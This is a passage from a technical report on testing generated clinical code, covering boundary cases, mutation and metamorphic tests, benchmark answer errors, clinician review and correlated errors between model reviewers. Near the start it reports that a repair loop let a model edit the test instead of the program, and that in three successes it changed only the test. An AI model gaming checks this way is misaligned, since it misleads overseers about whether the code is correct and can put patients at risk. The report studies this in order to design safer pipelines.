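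Some of this difference may arise because the bugs that needed revision were harder. The model-written tests could also be wrong, and newer models may do better. Even when the model learned only whether its fix had passed, 8 of the 14 fixes that eventually passed still failed the hidden tests. The loop also let the model edit the test instead of the program, and in three of the 22 successes it changed only the test. A pipeline for clinical code should keep the expected answers where the repairing model can't edit them.

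The hospital can avoid this problem by dividing the cases into two sets before the model writes any code. The model can use the first set for repairs, and the hospital can run the finished program once on the second, which the model has not been given. If the program fails there and the model uses those failures to repair it, the hospital needs new cases for a fair estimate. Extra cases are expensive when doctors have to supply the answers, which may be why small sets are so common.

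### Errors that an average hides

Errors in code seldom affect all kinds of patients equally, so a program that scores 91% overall can be wrong much more often for one group. Suppose 12 of the 100 test patients came from another hospital that reports urea in different units. If the program is right for all 88 local patients but only three of the other 12, its accuracy is 91% overall and 25% for patients from the other hospital.

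A total for a collection of programs can also hide failures concentrated in a few of them. Zhong and colleagues tested each of 55 calculators on 20 new cases and found 56 wrong answers in total when the inputs were correct. Three calculators that failed almost every time could account for all 56, even if the other 52 were perfect. A hospital that uses only one calculator therefore needs the result for that calculator.

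When one answer is much more common than the others, a useless program can score well. If 5% of patients have a condition, a function that always returns `False` is right for 95% of patients and would pass a 90% accuracy threshold. A generated function can return `False` for everyone when it checks for an invented medical code that matches no patient.

A second task in CodeClinic shows the problem, though in models that decide each case afresh. A model reviews an intensive-care patient every four hours and either continues monitoring or recommends more urgent care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right choice 76.2% of the time on a sample of the cases. In the full set, more urgent care was the right choice at 20,114 of the 26,000 reviews, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 77.4%.

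To find such faults, a tester has to count errors separately for each group of patients and each possible answer. Each group is smaller than the whole set, so the evidence about it is weaker. Even if the program had been right for all 12 transferred patients, its failure rate among such patients could be as high as 22%.

### Wrong answers in the test set

All these calculations depend on the annotated answers being correct. Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench looked mainly at the calculators' code. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined the answers in the benchmark's original test set. The benchmark's developers had produced these answers by having GPT-4 extract values from patients' notes and then running the calculators on those values.

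Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, check each of the 1,047 answers five times. They flagged 279 answers (26.6%), covering 40 of the 55 calculators, because at least four of the five checks found a clinically significant error. Gemini then recalculated every answer without seeing the original. By this method, 286 answers (27.3%) were likely wrong because the new result differed by more than 5% or the note didn't support any answer. Both methods use the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

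Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the cases where Gemini and the benchmark disagreed most, one physician per case. The benchmark's original answers matched the physicians' in 10 cases (20%), and Gemini's answers matched them in 37 (74%). These percentages don't describe the whole test set, because the researchers chose cases where Gemini and the benchmark disagreed. The standard was also lenient for whole-number scores, counting a difference of one point as a match. For CURB-65, one point can separate treatment at home from treatment in hospital.

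One note gives a haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL and doesn't mention albumin. GPT-4 recorded 17.1 as the albumin level, which is impossible in a living patient. The benchmark therefore listed the patient's anion gap, a measure used to investigate excess acid in the blood, as −2.75 after correction for albumin. Without the correction, the gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is far above normal and fits a patient with severe acidosis.

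Such an error matters only in a test that starts from the note. In a unit test that supplies an albumin of 17.1, a correct program also returns −2.75 and passes. Ye and colleagues also found a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, that counted one of its inputs twice. Even in a unit test that supplies the inputs, a correct program would fail every case in which that script had inflated the answer.

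Other answers were disputable because the question was incomplete. Many notes describe weeks of illness without saying which day to score. The rules also change. Older CDC advice multiplied a methadone dose above 60 mg a day by 12 to get its morphine equivalent, and the current advice multiplies it by 4.7, so a daily dose of 80 mg converts to either 960 mg or 376 mg of morphine.

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the corrected ones. Wrong answers also harmed training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, identically except that they rewarded one for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%, a difference of about seven cases. On the larger set of 887 cases,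 the gap was 8.7 points, though most of those answers came from Gemini, which gives the second copy an advantage.

### When the loop repairs correct code

A wrong annotated answer can make a repair loop damage a correct program. The 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL should score 2, but an annotated answer based on the "above 20" limit from Krohn-Grimberghe would be 1. Code that correctly uses 19.6 would fail, and the loop would return the expected score of 1 and the actual score of 2 to the model. The easiest repair is to change `bun > 19.6` to `bun > 20`, which passes the test but puts the wrong limit in the code.

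*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can make its code worse by repairing it against tests it wrote itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% of 164 short, ordinary programming problems on its first attempt. Two rounds of repair with correct tests raised its score to 94.5%, while repair with its own tests lowered it to 79.3%.

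About 89% of the expected outputs in those tests were right, but only 57% of the problems had a set of tests with no mistakes. Programs that failed the tests were more often correct than incorrect, so most repairs started from code that was already correct. The score fell less, to 86.6%, when the researchers reported only that a program had failed and left out the expected output.

The models in that study are from 2024, and newer ones should write better tests and reject bad ones more often. But better code also makes the accuracy of the annotated answers more important. If a program is wrong for 2% of patients and 5% of the annotated answers are wrong, most failures will come from the wrong answers. A program that passes all 100 cases when five of the answers are wrong must be wrong for those five patients. With 15 wrong answers, a correct program would score 85%, and CodeClinic's loop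 would send it back for repair.

Such mistakes are harder to notice when the same model writes the program and the tests. One misreading of the guideline can then enter both the code and the expected answer, just as it can enter both sides of the comparison in the round-trip test. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of software repair by language models, includes tests that agreed with the model's own repair but not with what the developers intended.

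A safer loop would hold each failure until somebody has compared the expected answer with the guideline. This takes less work than checking every answer in advance, because good code fails few cases. It won't find a wrong expected answer if the code gives the same wrong answer, so the hospital should also have somebody check a sample of the passing cases.

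## Designing test cases to expose errors

Checking expected answers takes time, so each test case should have a good chance of exposing an error. Typical patients rarely expose one. Suppose a CURB-65 program gives the urea point when urea nitrogen is above 20 mg/dL instead of above 19.6 mg/dL and, for illustration, that 2% of patients have a result that would reveal the mistake. Testing 20 random patients would have a 33% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 149 patients. One invented patient with a urea nitrogen of exactly 20 mg/dL would expose it.

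### Values on and beside each boundary

For each condition, the tester needs one value that just misses the point and one that just earns it.

| Condition | No point | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Urea above 7 mmol/L | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30 breaths a minute or more | 29 | 30 |
| Systolic pressure below 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Diastolic pressure of 60 or less | 61 | 60 |
| Age 65 or over | 64 | 65 |

Apart from the value in the table, each patient is a healthy 40-year-old, so the expected score is 0 or 1 and a failure points to a single line of code. The case with a systolic pressure of 90 fails if a model copied the limit from the Canadian family physicians' card, and the cases at 30, 60 and 65 fail if it copied Cheung's summary. The advice changes with the score, so the set also needs patients with scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the program receives urea nitrogen with decimals, the urea cases become 19.6 and 19.7,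 and the one at 19.6 also exposes Python's rounding error.

*A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* (Furberg, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of an app based on an American guideline about children's risk of heart disease. The team wrote over 400 test cases for single rules, with values at, below and above each limit, and over 70 realistic scenarios that combined several kinds of data. Turning the guideline into rules had already exposed a boundary error in the guideline. One age group ended at 3 and the next began at 3, so a three-year-old belonged to both.

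### Branches and conditions

Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches, or possible paths from each condition, that the tests have taken. For `if age >= 65`, full coverage needs at least one patient who gets the point and one who doesn't. A tool can measure coverage and list the branches that no test has reached. But the four patients in the earlier unit test give the CURB-65 function 100% branch coverage, and a draft with `age > 65` and no systolic condition still passes that test.

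Branch coverage can miss errors in the blood pressure line, which joins two conditions with "or", because it requires only that the whole line be true once and false once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires cases in which each condition changes the result by itself. The readings 120/80, 85/65 and 110/55 are enough here. Compared with 120/80, 85/65 changes only the systolic condition and 110/55 changes only the diastolic one. The 85/65 case exposes a draft that ignores systolic pressure.

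The tester has to work out these readings from the guideline. A tool that measures MC/DC on the faulty draft would find only one condition on that line, so it wouldn't require a test with the 85/65 patient.

High coverage is also weak evidence that tests will find errors in a new draft. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java programs with known bugs. Coverage gave some indication of which models' tests would catch real bugs when the models worked from correct code, but it was not a reliable guide when the code could already contain the bug.

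### Missing, impossible and wrongly scaled inputs

Real records contain values that guidelines don't mention, and the CURB-65 function handles several of them badly.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| A missing urea result that arrives as `NaN` ("not a number") | No point and no warning, because `NaN > 7` is false |
| A diastolic pressure of 0, entered because nobody measured it | A point for low blood pressure |
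| Swapped pressures, so that 130/80 arrives as 80/130 | A point for low blood pressure, because 80 is below 90 |
| A 40-year-old's age in months (480) | A point for age |

The hospital has to choose the expected answers for such cases. The safest choice is usually for the program to withhold the score and report which value is faulty. A range check on each input would catch the 0 and the 480 but not an unconverted American urea result of 14, because a sick patient can have a urea of 14 mmol/L. A test for that error has to include the unit and confirm that the program converts the value or rejects it.

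### Tests that need no known answer

A metamorphic test compares the program's answers to two related inputs. Nobody has to know the right answer to either, only how the two answers should relate. Under CURB-65, for example, making a patient older must never lower the score:

```python
from random import choice, randint, uniform

for _ in range(10_000):
    p = dict(confusion=choice([True, False]), urea=uniform(2, 30),
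             resp_rate=randint(10, 45), sys_bp=randint(70, 180),
             dia_bp=randint(40, 110), age=randint(18, 90))
    older = dict(p, age=p["age"] + 10)
    assert curb65(**older)[0] >= curb65(**p)[0]
```

If a draft had `age <= 65`, this test would fail almost immediately. Similar tests can add confusion as a symptom, raise the urea or lower the blood pressure. A hospital can also run these tests on thousands of its own past records without asking a doctor to annotate any.

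Changing the units must not change the score. Suppose a program accepts either urea in mmol/L or blood urea nitrogen in mg/dL, with limits of 7 mmol/L and 20 mg/dL. A urea of 7.1 mmol/L earns a point, but the same result converted to 19.9 mg/dL of urea nitrogen doesn't, so at least one limit must be wrong. Random values would seldom fall between the two limits, so the tester should include values near them.

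Metamorphic tests miss errors that preserve the relation. Code with `age > 65` passes the test above, because older patients still never score lower. Testers also need a source for the relations. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes 12 for models that predict outcomes from hospital records, each based on a clinical guideline. Its small pilot was meant to show that the approach is workable, so it provides little evidence of how many errors such tests would find.

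### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is the share that fail at least one test. Hall and Eiers planted faults in their dialysis requirements for a similar purpose. Here are four mutants of the CURB-65 function, run against the earlier unit test with four patients:

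| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| No line for confusion | Detected: the third patient scores 4 instead of 5 |
| `age > 65` in place of `age >= 65` | Missed: no patient is exactly 65 |
| `and` in place of `or` in the blood pressure line | Missed: no patient has only one low pressure |
| `score > 3` in place of `score >= 3` | Missed: no patient scores 3, and the test ignores the advice |

The mutation score is 25%, and the tester can use each missed fault to decide what to add. The clear-headed 65-year-old from the start of this report, with normal urea, 30 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 110/60, would expose all three. The test would have to check the advice as well as the score, because the last mutant computes the correct score of 3 and then suggests home treatment. Using a separate patient for each fault would make the faults easier to locate.

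Some mutants survive because they don't change the function's behavior. Changing `score == 2` to `score >= 2` has no effect, for example, because the function has already returned an answer for every score of 3 or more. Someone has to read the surviving mutants before concluding that tests are missing.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the original code is correct. Suppose the draft has `age > 65` and a test wrongly expects no point at 65. A mutant with `age >= 65` is correct but fails this test, so the tool counts it as a detected fault. Mutation testing also requires every test to pass on the unaltered program, so it leaves out any test that has exposed a real error.

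### Tests that a model writes from the code

A language model can quickly write dozens of test cases with expected answers. If it can see the code, however, it often bases those answers on what the code does. If a score should give a point to patients aged 65 or older but the draft code uses `age > 65`, the model may write a test that expects no point for a 65-year-old. The faulty draft passes, and the test fails when somebody later corrects the code.

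In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied tests written by a language model for three large Python projects. They planted faults in 145 past code changes, kept the detectable faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed the fault. Test-writing tools normally discard the tests that expose the fault, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

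Of the tests that protected a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history studied. The researchers put the same fault back into each later version, which makes this result less surprising. Tests written by the projects' developers caught 6% to 36% of these faults at some later point.

Real bugs have a similar effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, once from the buggy version of each method and once from the corrected version.

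| Code the model saw | Tests that expose the bug | Tests that require the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Corrected version | 8.51% | 0.46% |

The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most harmful ones from buggy code, so a more capable model won't necessarily avoid the problem. Tests worked better when a model first described what each method was meant to do and then wrote them from the description alone. These tests found bugs in an average of 73 methods, compared with 45 for tests written from the code and 52 for tests written from both.

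In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty solutions to short Python tasks. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description detected about 25%, although both sets ran at least 95% of the lines on average. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code didn't close the gap. Writing tests from deliberately vague descriptions still gave better results than writing them from the code, which is encouraging for clinical guidelines with loose wording.

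The main weakness of tests written by language models seems to be the expected answers rather than the choice of inputs. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), models wrote tests for 6,066 programs with hard-to-find faults. The researchers selected tests for high coverage or a high mutation score. About a third of the faults caused wrong outputs during these tests, but the tests reported only 1% to 2% of the faults because the expected answers were wrong or too weak.

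Writing new expected answers from the task description, without seeing the code, raised detection by an average of 6.6 percentage points for tests selected by mutation score. Hamidi and colleagues report no gain for tests selected by coverage, which is odd because correct expected answers should help any test that triggers a fault.

Models write much better tests when they know what the error was. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the corrections for 29 real Python bugs, and its tests detected 20 of them. The projects' existing tests detected five, but people had written those without knowing about the bugs, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better at testing than people. It does suggest that once somebody finds an error in clinical code, a model can write a test to catch the same error if it returns.

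### Tests written before the code

Tests written before the code can't be copied from it. Programmers call this approach test-driven development, or acceptance-test-driven development when the tests describe what the users need. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes its use at a medical centre in Dallas to build an alert for emergency nurses. The alert appears when a nurse is about to give an oral medicine to a patient with a suspected stroke and nobody has checked that the patient can swallow safely.

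The team wrote the requirements as spreadsheet tables that clinicians could review. The tables covered who should see the alert, what should trigger it, which patients it applied to and what should happen after the nurse responded. A testing program then compared the tables with the alert's settings in the hospital's record system. Before the team built the alert, every test failed, as it should, because a test that passes at that stage isn't checking anything. During the build, one test showed that the alert would stay off for only 2 hours, instead of 24, after a nurse had confirmed that oral medicines were allowed, so nurses would have seen it repeatedly.

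The tests missed another error because the tables contained it too. The rule looked for scheduled oral medicines, but emergency patients often receive them "as needed". The team discovered this only when it ran the alert silently on real patients. It then revised the test and changed the rule to pass it. A team working from a published guideline can similarly write the boundary cases and their answers from the guideline's text before asking a model for the code.

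A model can help design test cases, but it needs precise instructions. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications for 165 programs and asked for complete sets of tests. They then ran the tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, with one requirement broken in each version. Claude Opus 5's tests did best but detected only 55.5% of the faulty versions, and GPT-6 Astra's detected 50.1%. Both models understood the specifications well enough to write programs that passed over 90% of the reference tests.

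Tests written by weaker models often lacked the combinations of inputs needed to expose a fault. In one example, a command had to accept several files, but the faulty version ignored the second. A weaker model's test used only one file and missed the fault. A set of CURB-65 tests has the same gap if systolic and diastolic pressure are either both low or both normal in every case. Asking the model for a case on each side of every limit, and for a case where each condition is met alone, should work better than asking it to "write tests".

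Listing the requirements before writing tests also helps. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) at Google had an agent write down what each piece of code must do before it wrote the tests. With up to five attempts per bug, this raised detection of 90 past bugs by 9.8 percentage points, to 63.2%. When the list included the requirement that the bug had broken, the tests caught the bug 54.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% otherwise. The agent worked from the corrected code, which made the task easier than testing a faulty draft.

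Someone still has to check the expected values in tests that a language model writes. In *Medical Data Pecking* (Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o used web searches to write tests for medical datasets, such as a check on the share of patients with type 2 diabetes who also have fatty liver disease. Only 43% to 61% of the tests in each set had accurate expected values. Guideline thresholds are easier to look up than such statistics, and newer models should do better.

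Writing the tests first doesn't make them independent if the same model then writes the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes and revises both the tests and the code. Most of the system's failed programs passed its own tests and failed only the hidden ones.

### Recommendations missing from the code

Coverage and mutation scores are based only on the code that exists. Suppose a model translates nine of a guideline's ten recommendations into code and omits the one for pregnant patients. Because the missing recommendation has no code to run or alter, tests can reach 100% branch coverage and detect every planted fault without including a pregnant patient.

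To find parts of a guideline that the code omits, the tester has to measure how much of the guideline the test cases cover. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* describes a plan to do this for Watson for Oncology, an IBM system whose reasoning its users couldn't inspect. The researchers planned to invent a patient for every path through the Dutch colorectal cancer guideline that led to a different recommendation. The same approach works for generated code if the test cases for each recommendation include at least one patient who should receive it and one who just fails to qualify.

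*How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes a check in which researchers ran a prescribing program on nearly every combination of a limited set of patient characteristics, then tried to reconstruct the guideline from the program's answers. If the program lacks a recommendation, the reconstruction should lack it too, and a reader can notice the gap by comparing the reconstruction with the original guideline.

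Both methods need an accurate account of what the guideline contains. If the model that wrote the code also lists the recommendations to test, it may omit the same recommendation from both the code and the list, so a person should check the list against the guideline.

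## Review by clinicians and by a second model

A clinician can compare generated code with the guideline without test patients. Most clinicians don't read code, so they need a plain-language version. Gupta and colleagues tried this with the rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from NICE's recommendations on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer. For each recommendation, three clinicians saw NICE's sentence, the ASP rule and a plain-language version of the rule. They independently marked each translation as correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or absent.

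### What the clinicians found

The main pipeline, which worked step by step, produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. The clinicians judged most translations correct. The most common fault was an omission from an otherwise sound rule, while incorrect rules and invented content were rare. Results were worse for lung cancer, where NICE's wording varies more. All six worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guideline, so the lung results probably better indicate how the pipeline would perform on a new document.

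A typical omission was the word "urgent". A rule without it still recommends the right test, but the patient may wait longer for it. In another case the model wrote `need("surveillance")` and left out that the surveillance was for pancreatic cancer.

The model also made errors in the order of events. NICE advises doctors to offer a certain CT scan before draining the bile duct, because a drain can make the scan harder to interpret. The model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action, so the rule recommended the scan but omitted the instruction to do it first.

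The model made one small invention in the pancreatic rules, writing "pancreatic protocol CT", a specialised scan, where NICE wrote only "CT". It probably did this because the longer term appears often in the surrounding text. Both scans exist, so looking up the term in a medical dictionary would not have exposed the error. The clinicians could see it because they had the original sentence to compare.

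Gupta and colleagues also had the model write the rules in a single step. For lung cancer this was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it left more recommendations untranslated. They prefer the step-by-step version because a partly wrong rule is easier to find and correct than a missing one. That is true during review, but an undetected error can lead to harmful advice where a missing rule would have led to none.

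The study measured the clinicians' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Kappa was 0.72 for the step-by-step rules on both cancers, and 0.73 and 0.86 for the single-step rules. If two clinicians each marked 80% of the rules correct and put the rest in one other category, they would agree on 68% of rules by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.72 would then mean that they agreed on about 91% of rules and differed on about four of the 40 pancreatic rules. Some disagreement is likely because the category for missing information covers only rules that are "still clinically effective", and clinicians can differ on whether a rule that omits "urgent" qualifies. All three reviewers could also agree on a rule because they overlooked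 the same fault.

### The same rules on 20 patients

Oncologists then wrote descriptions of 20 patients with pancreatic cancer. A language model turned each description into facts that the rules could use, and a solver worked out the recommendations. On average, 89% of the recommendations the program gave were right (its precision). Although the clinicians had approved most of the rules, the program gave an average of only 77% of the recommendations it should have given (its recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.825.

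Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the step that read the patient's description, which left out some facts and added others. They don't report how many errors came from that step and how many from the rules. A rule applies only if every condition matches a recorded fact exactly, and some conditions were long phrases, such as "enhancing solid component in the cyst". If the model records only "solid component", the solver finds no match and doesn't produce the recommendation. Rules with several conditions are more likely to fail, because every fact has to be right.

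This also helps explain why recall was lower than precision. Omitting a single fact can keep a rule from firing, whereas a false recommendation usually requires the model to add a false fact. To measure the rules alone, a tester would have to supply facts that a person had checked, as Zhong and colleagues did with the inputs to their calculators.

The 20 patients triggered about 64% of the rules, so the clinicians' reading was the only evidence that the rest of the rules were right.

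### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Suppose a model drafts the CURB-65 score in ASP, with one rule for each way of earning a point and a last rule that counts the points:

```
point("confusion") :- have("confusion").
point("breathing") :- resp_rate(X), X >= 30.
point("systolic")  :- sys_bp(X), X < 90.
point("diastolic") :- dia_bp(X), X <= 60.
point("age")       :- age(X), X > 65.
score(N)           :- N = #count { P : point(P) }.
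```

The draft has four faults.

| What the reviewer reads | Fault |
|---|---|
| "A patient with confusion gets the confusion point." | The score counts only new confusion, so a patient with long-standing dementia could wrongly get the point. |
| "A patient older than 65 gets the age point." | A patient of exactly 65 should get it too. |
| "A patient with a systolic pressure below 90 gets the systolic point." "A patient with a diastolic pressure of 60 or less gets the diastolic point." | A patient with a pressure of 85/50 gets two points instead of one. |
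| Nothing | There is no rule for urea. |

A careful reviewer can find the faults in the confusion and age rules by comparing each sentence with the original. The blood pressure fault is harder to see because both limits are correct, and the error arises only when the last rule counts the two points separately. If both rules awarded `point("low blood pressure")`, the solver would count it once, but the plain-language sentences would look almost the same as they do now.

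Because the urea rule is missing, reviewers have no sentence about it to read. The clinicians in Gupta and colleagues' study could notice a missing rule because they started from NICE's recommendations and could see when one had no translation. A reviewer who starts from the code has to remember which rules should be there. But the clinicians checked one recommendation at a time, which can still miss faults that involve several rules.

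Testing the draft on one or two patients may not reveal its errors. An alert 80-year-old with a urea of 9 mmol/L, a blood pressure of 85/50 and normal breathing should score 3, with points for urea, blood pressure and age. The draft also gives 3, because the extra blood pressure point cancels out the missing urea point.

The plain-language version can also hide a fault. *ASP2(C)NL*, a prototype that translates ASP into English, first uses a program to convert each rule into a stiff sentence with a fixed pattern, then uses ChatGPT to make the sentences more natural. The stiff sentences are safer to review because ChatGPT's rewriting can change their meaning. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of CURB-65 could turn "older than 65" into the familiar "65 or over", and the reviewer would then approve a sentence that doesn't match the code.

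### Trust in machine drafts

Research on machine-written clinical notes gives some idea of how well people correct drafts. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. Clinicians reviewing code may have no particular patient in mind, so they may lack the memory of a visit that a doctor can use to check a note.

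Reviewers can also trust a draft too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
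|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A clinician who has just approved 30 good rules may be similarly confident about the next one.

Other studies had similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but helped much less when the suggestions were biased.

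None of these experiments involved code, and a code reviewer has the advantage of reading the guideline's sentence next to the rule. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. Reviewers may therefore place the most trust in long rules with several exceptions, where a model is also most likely to make a mistake.

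One remedy is to ask clinicians for their own answer before they see the program's. For example, the hospital can ask what score the guideline gives an otherwise healthy 65-year-old, instead of showing them the rule for age. It can also plant faults and measure how many its reviewers miss, as mutation testing does for test cases. If the clinicians find 18 of 20 planted faults, their estimated miss rate is 10%, although with so few faults the true rate could be as high as 32%. Faults that a person invents may also be easier to notice than those a model makes.

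### Models that check models' work

A language model can review thousands of rules in the time a clinician needs for a few. In *AgentMD*, GPT-4 drafted 24,190 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. The same model then checked each draft by answering six questions, including whether the inputs were defined exactly as in the abstract, whether the calculation relied on any assumptions, and whether the code had bugs. Only the 2,164 drafts (9%) that passed on all six questions entered the final collection.

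Three people then judged 100 of these calculators, half of them the most cited and half chosen at random. The 2025 journal version reports average correctness of 87.6% for the calculations and 89.0% for the interpretation of the results. In the 2024 preprint, the calculation was fully correct in 83% of cases and partly correct in another 8%, and the averages appear to give about half credit for the partly correct ones. The calculation was therefore wrong or only partly correct in about one in six of the calculators that GPT-4 had approved.

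Some of these mistakes should have been easy to find. The most common calculation problem was the lack of a working Python function. For eight of the 100 calculators, the abstract wasn't suitable for writing a calculator, although GPT-4 had been told in one of the questions to reject any draft whose source lacked a clear method.

The calculators also did worse near their thresholds. GPT-4 had chosen the inputs for the 500 results, of which 42 (8.4%) were wrong. When people wrote 100 harder cases, many of them close to a threshold, for ten of the calculators, 16% of the results were wrong.

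The study can't show how much the check improved the collection, because nobody judged the 22,026 rejected drafts, some of which may have been sound. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably miss fewer errors. But it would still have only the source it is given, so it could approve a faithful copy of a mistaken source, such as Cheung's summary of CURB-65.

Shen and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, to both write and review the decision trees for MedGuideX. The model turned 3,796 recommendations into trees, then checked whether each tree was complete and clear, gave an output on every branch, and used only variables that the guideline supported. It rejected 996, about a quarter. A program converted the remaining 2,800 into Python functions, of which 2,793 passed further automated checks. The functions were for training another model, so no patient's care depended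 on them.

The researchers later compared one function with its guideline and found an error that had passed every check. The guideline, on urinary tract infections in children, calls for a catheter if the child can't provide a reliable clean-catch sample (urine caught in a container). The function could recommend both methods at once because the exception didn't override the general rule. Correcting the error changed the answers in four of the six "what if" training examples based on the function, but in neither of the two ordinary ones.

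Shen and colleagues also ran the functions again on nearly 10,000 training examples and reproduced every stored answer. Because the stored answers came from the same functions, this confirms that the functions behave consistently but can't reveal mistakes in them. The researchers don't estimate how many other functions contain errors like the one about urine samples.

A model's approval is weak evidence by itself. The Synthea expert rejected modules that Claude had scored at close to 100%. Review by a second model is more useful if the two models miss different errors.

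### When two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers miss a fraction *m1* and *m2* of the errors in some code. If their misses are unrelated, the fraction that both miss is *m1* × *m2*. If the same errors tend to fool both, a second term has to be added, which depends on the correlation between their misses:

```
both miss = m1 × m2 + correlation × √( m1 × (1 - m1) × m2 × (1 - m2) )
```

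If each checker misses 10% of errors, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches nine-tenths of the errors the first missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it catches a little under half of those errors, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none.

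In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula to study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They tested 15 models from five families on five sets of claims. When they read each model's judgments from its internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the internal activity, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

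The formula shows why choosing a different family helped so little. With both miss rates at 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving both miss rates reduces them to 2.0%. A hospital should therefore usually choose the most accurate reviewing model available, even if it resembles the model that wrote the code.

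A second model can make the same mistakes as the first, which makes it less useful as a reviewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. When one model graded another, it often accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

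Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts a group of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

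```
effective judges = n / (1 + (n - 1) × correlation)
```

For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At the same correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

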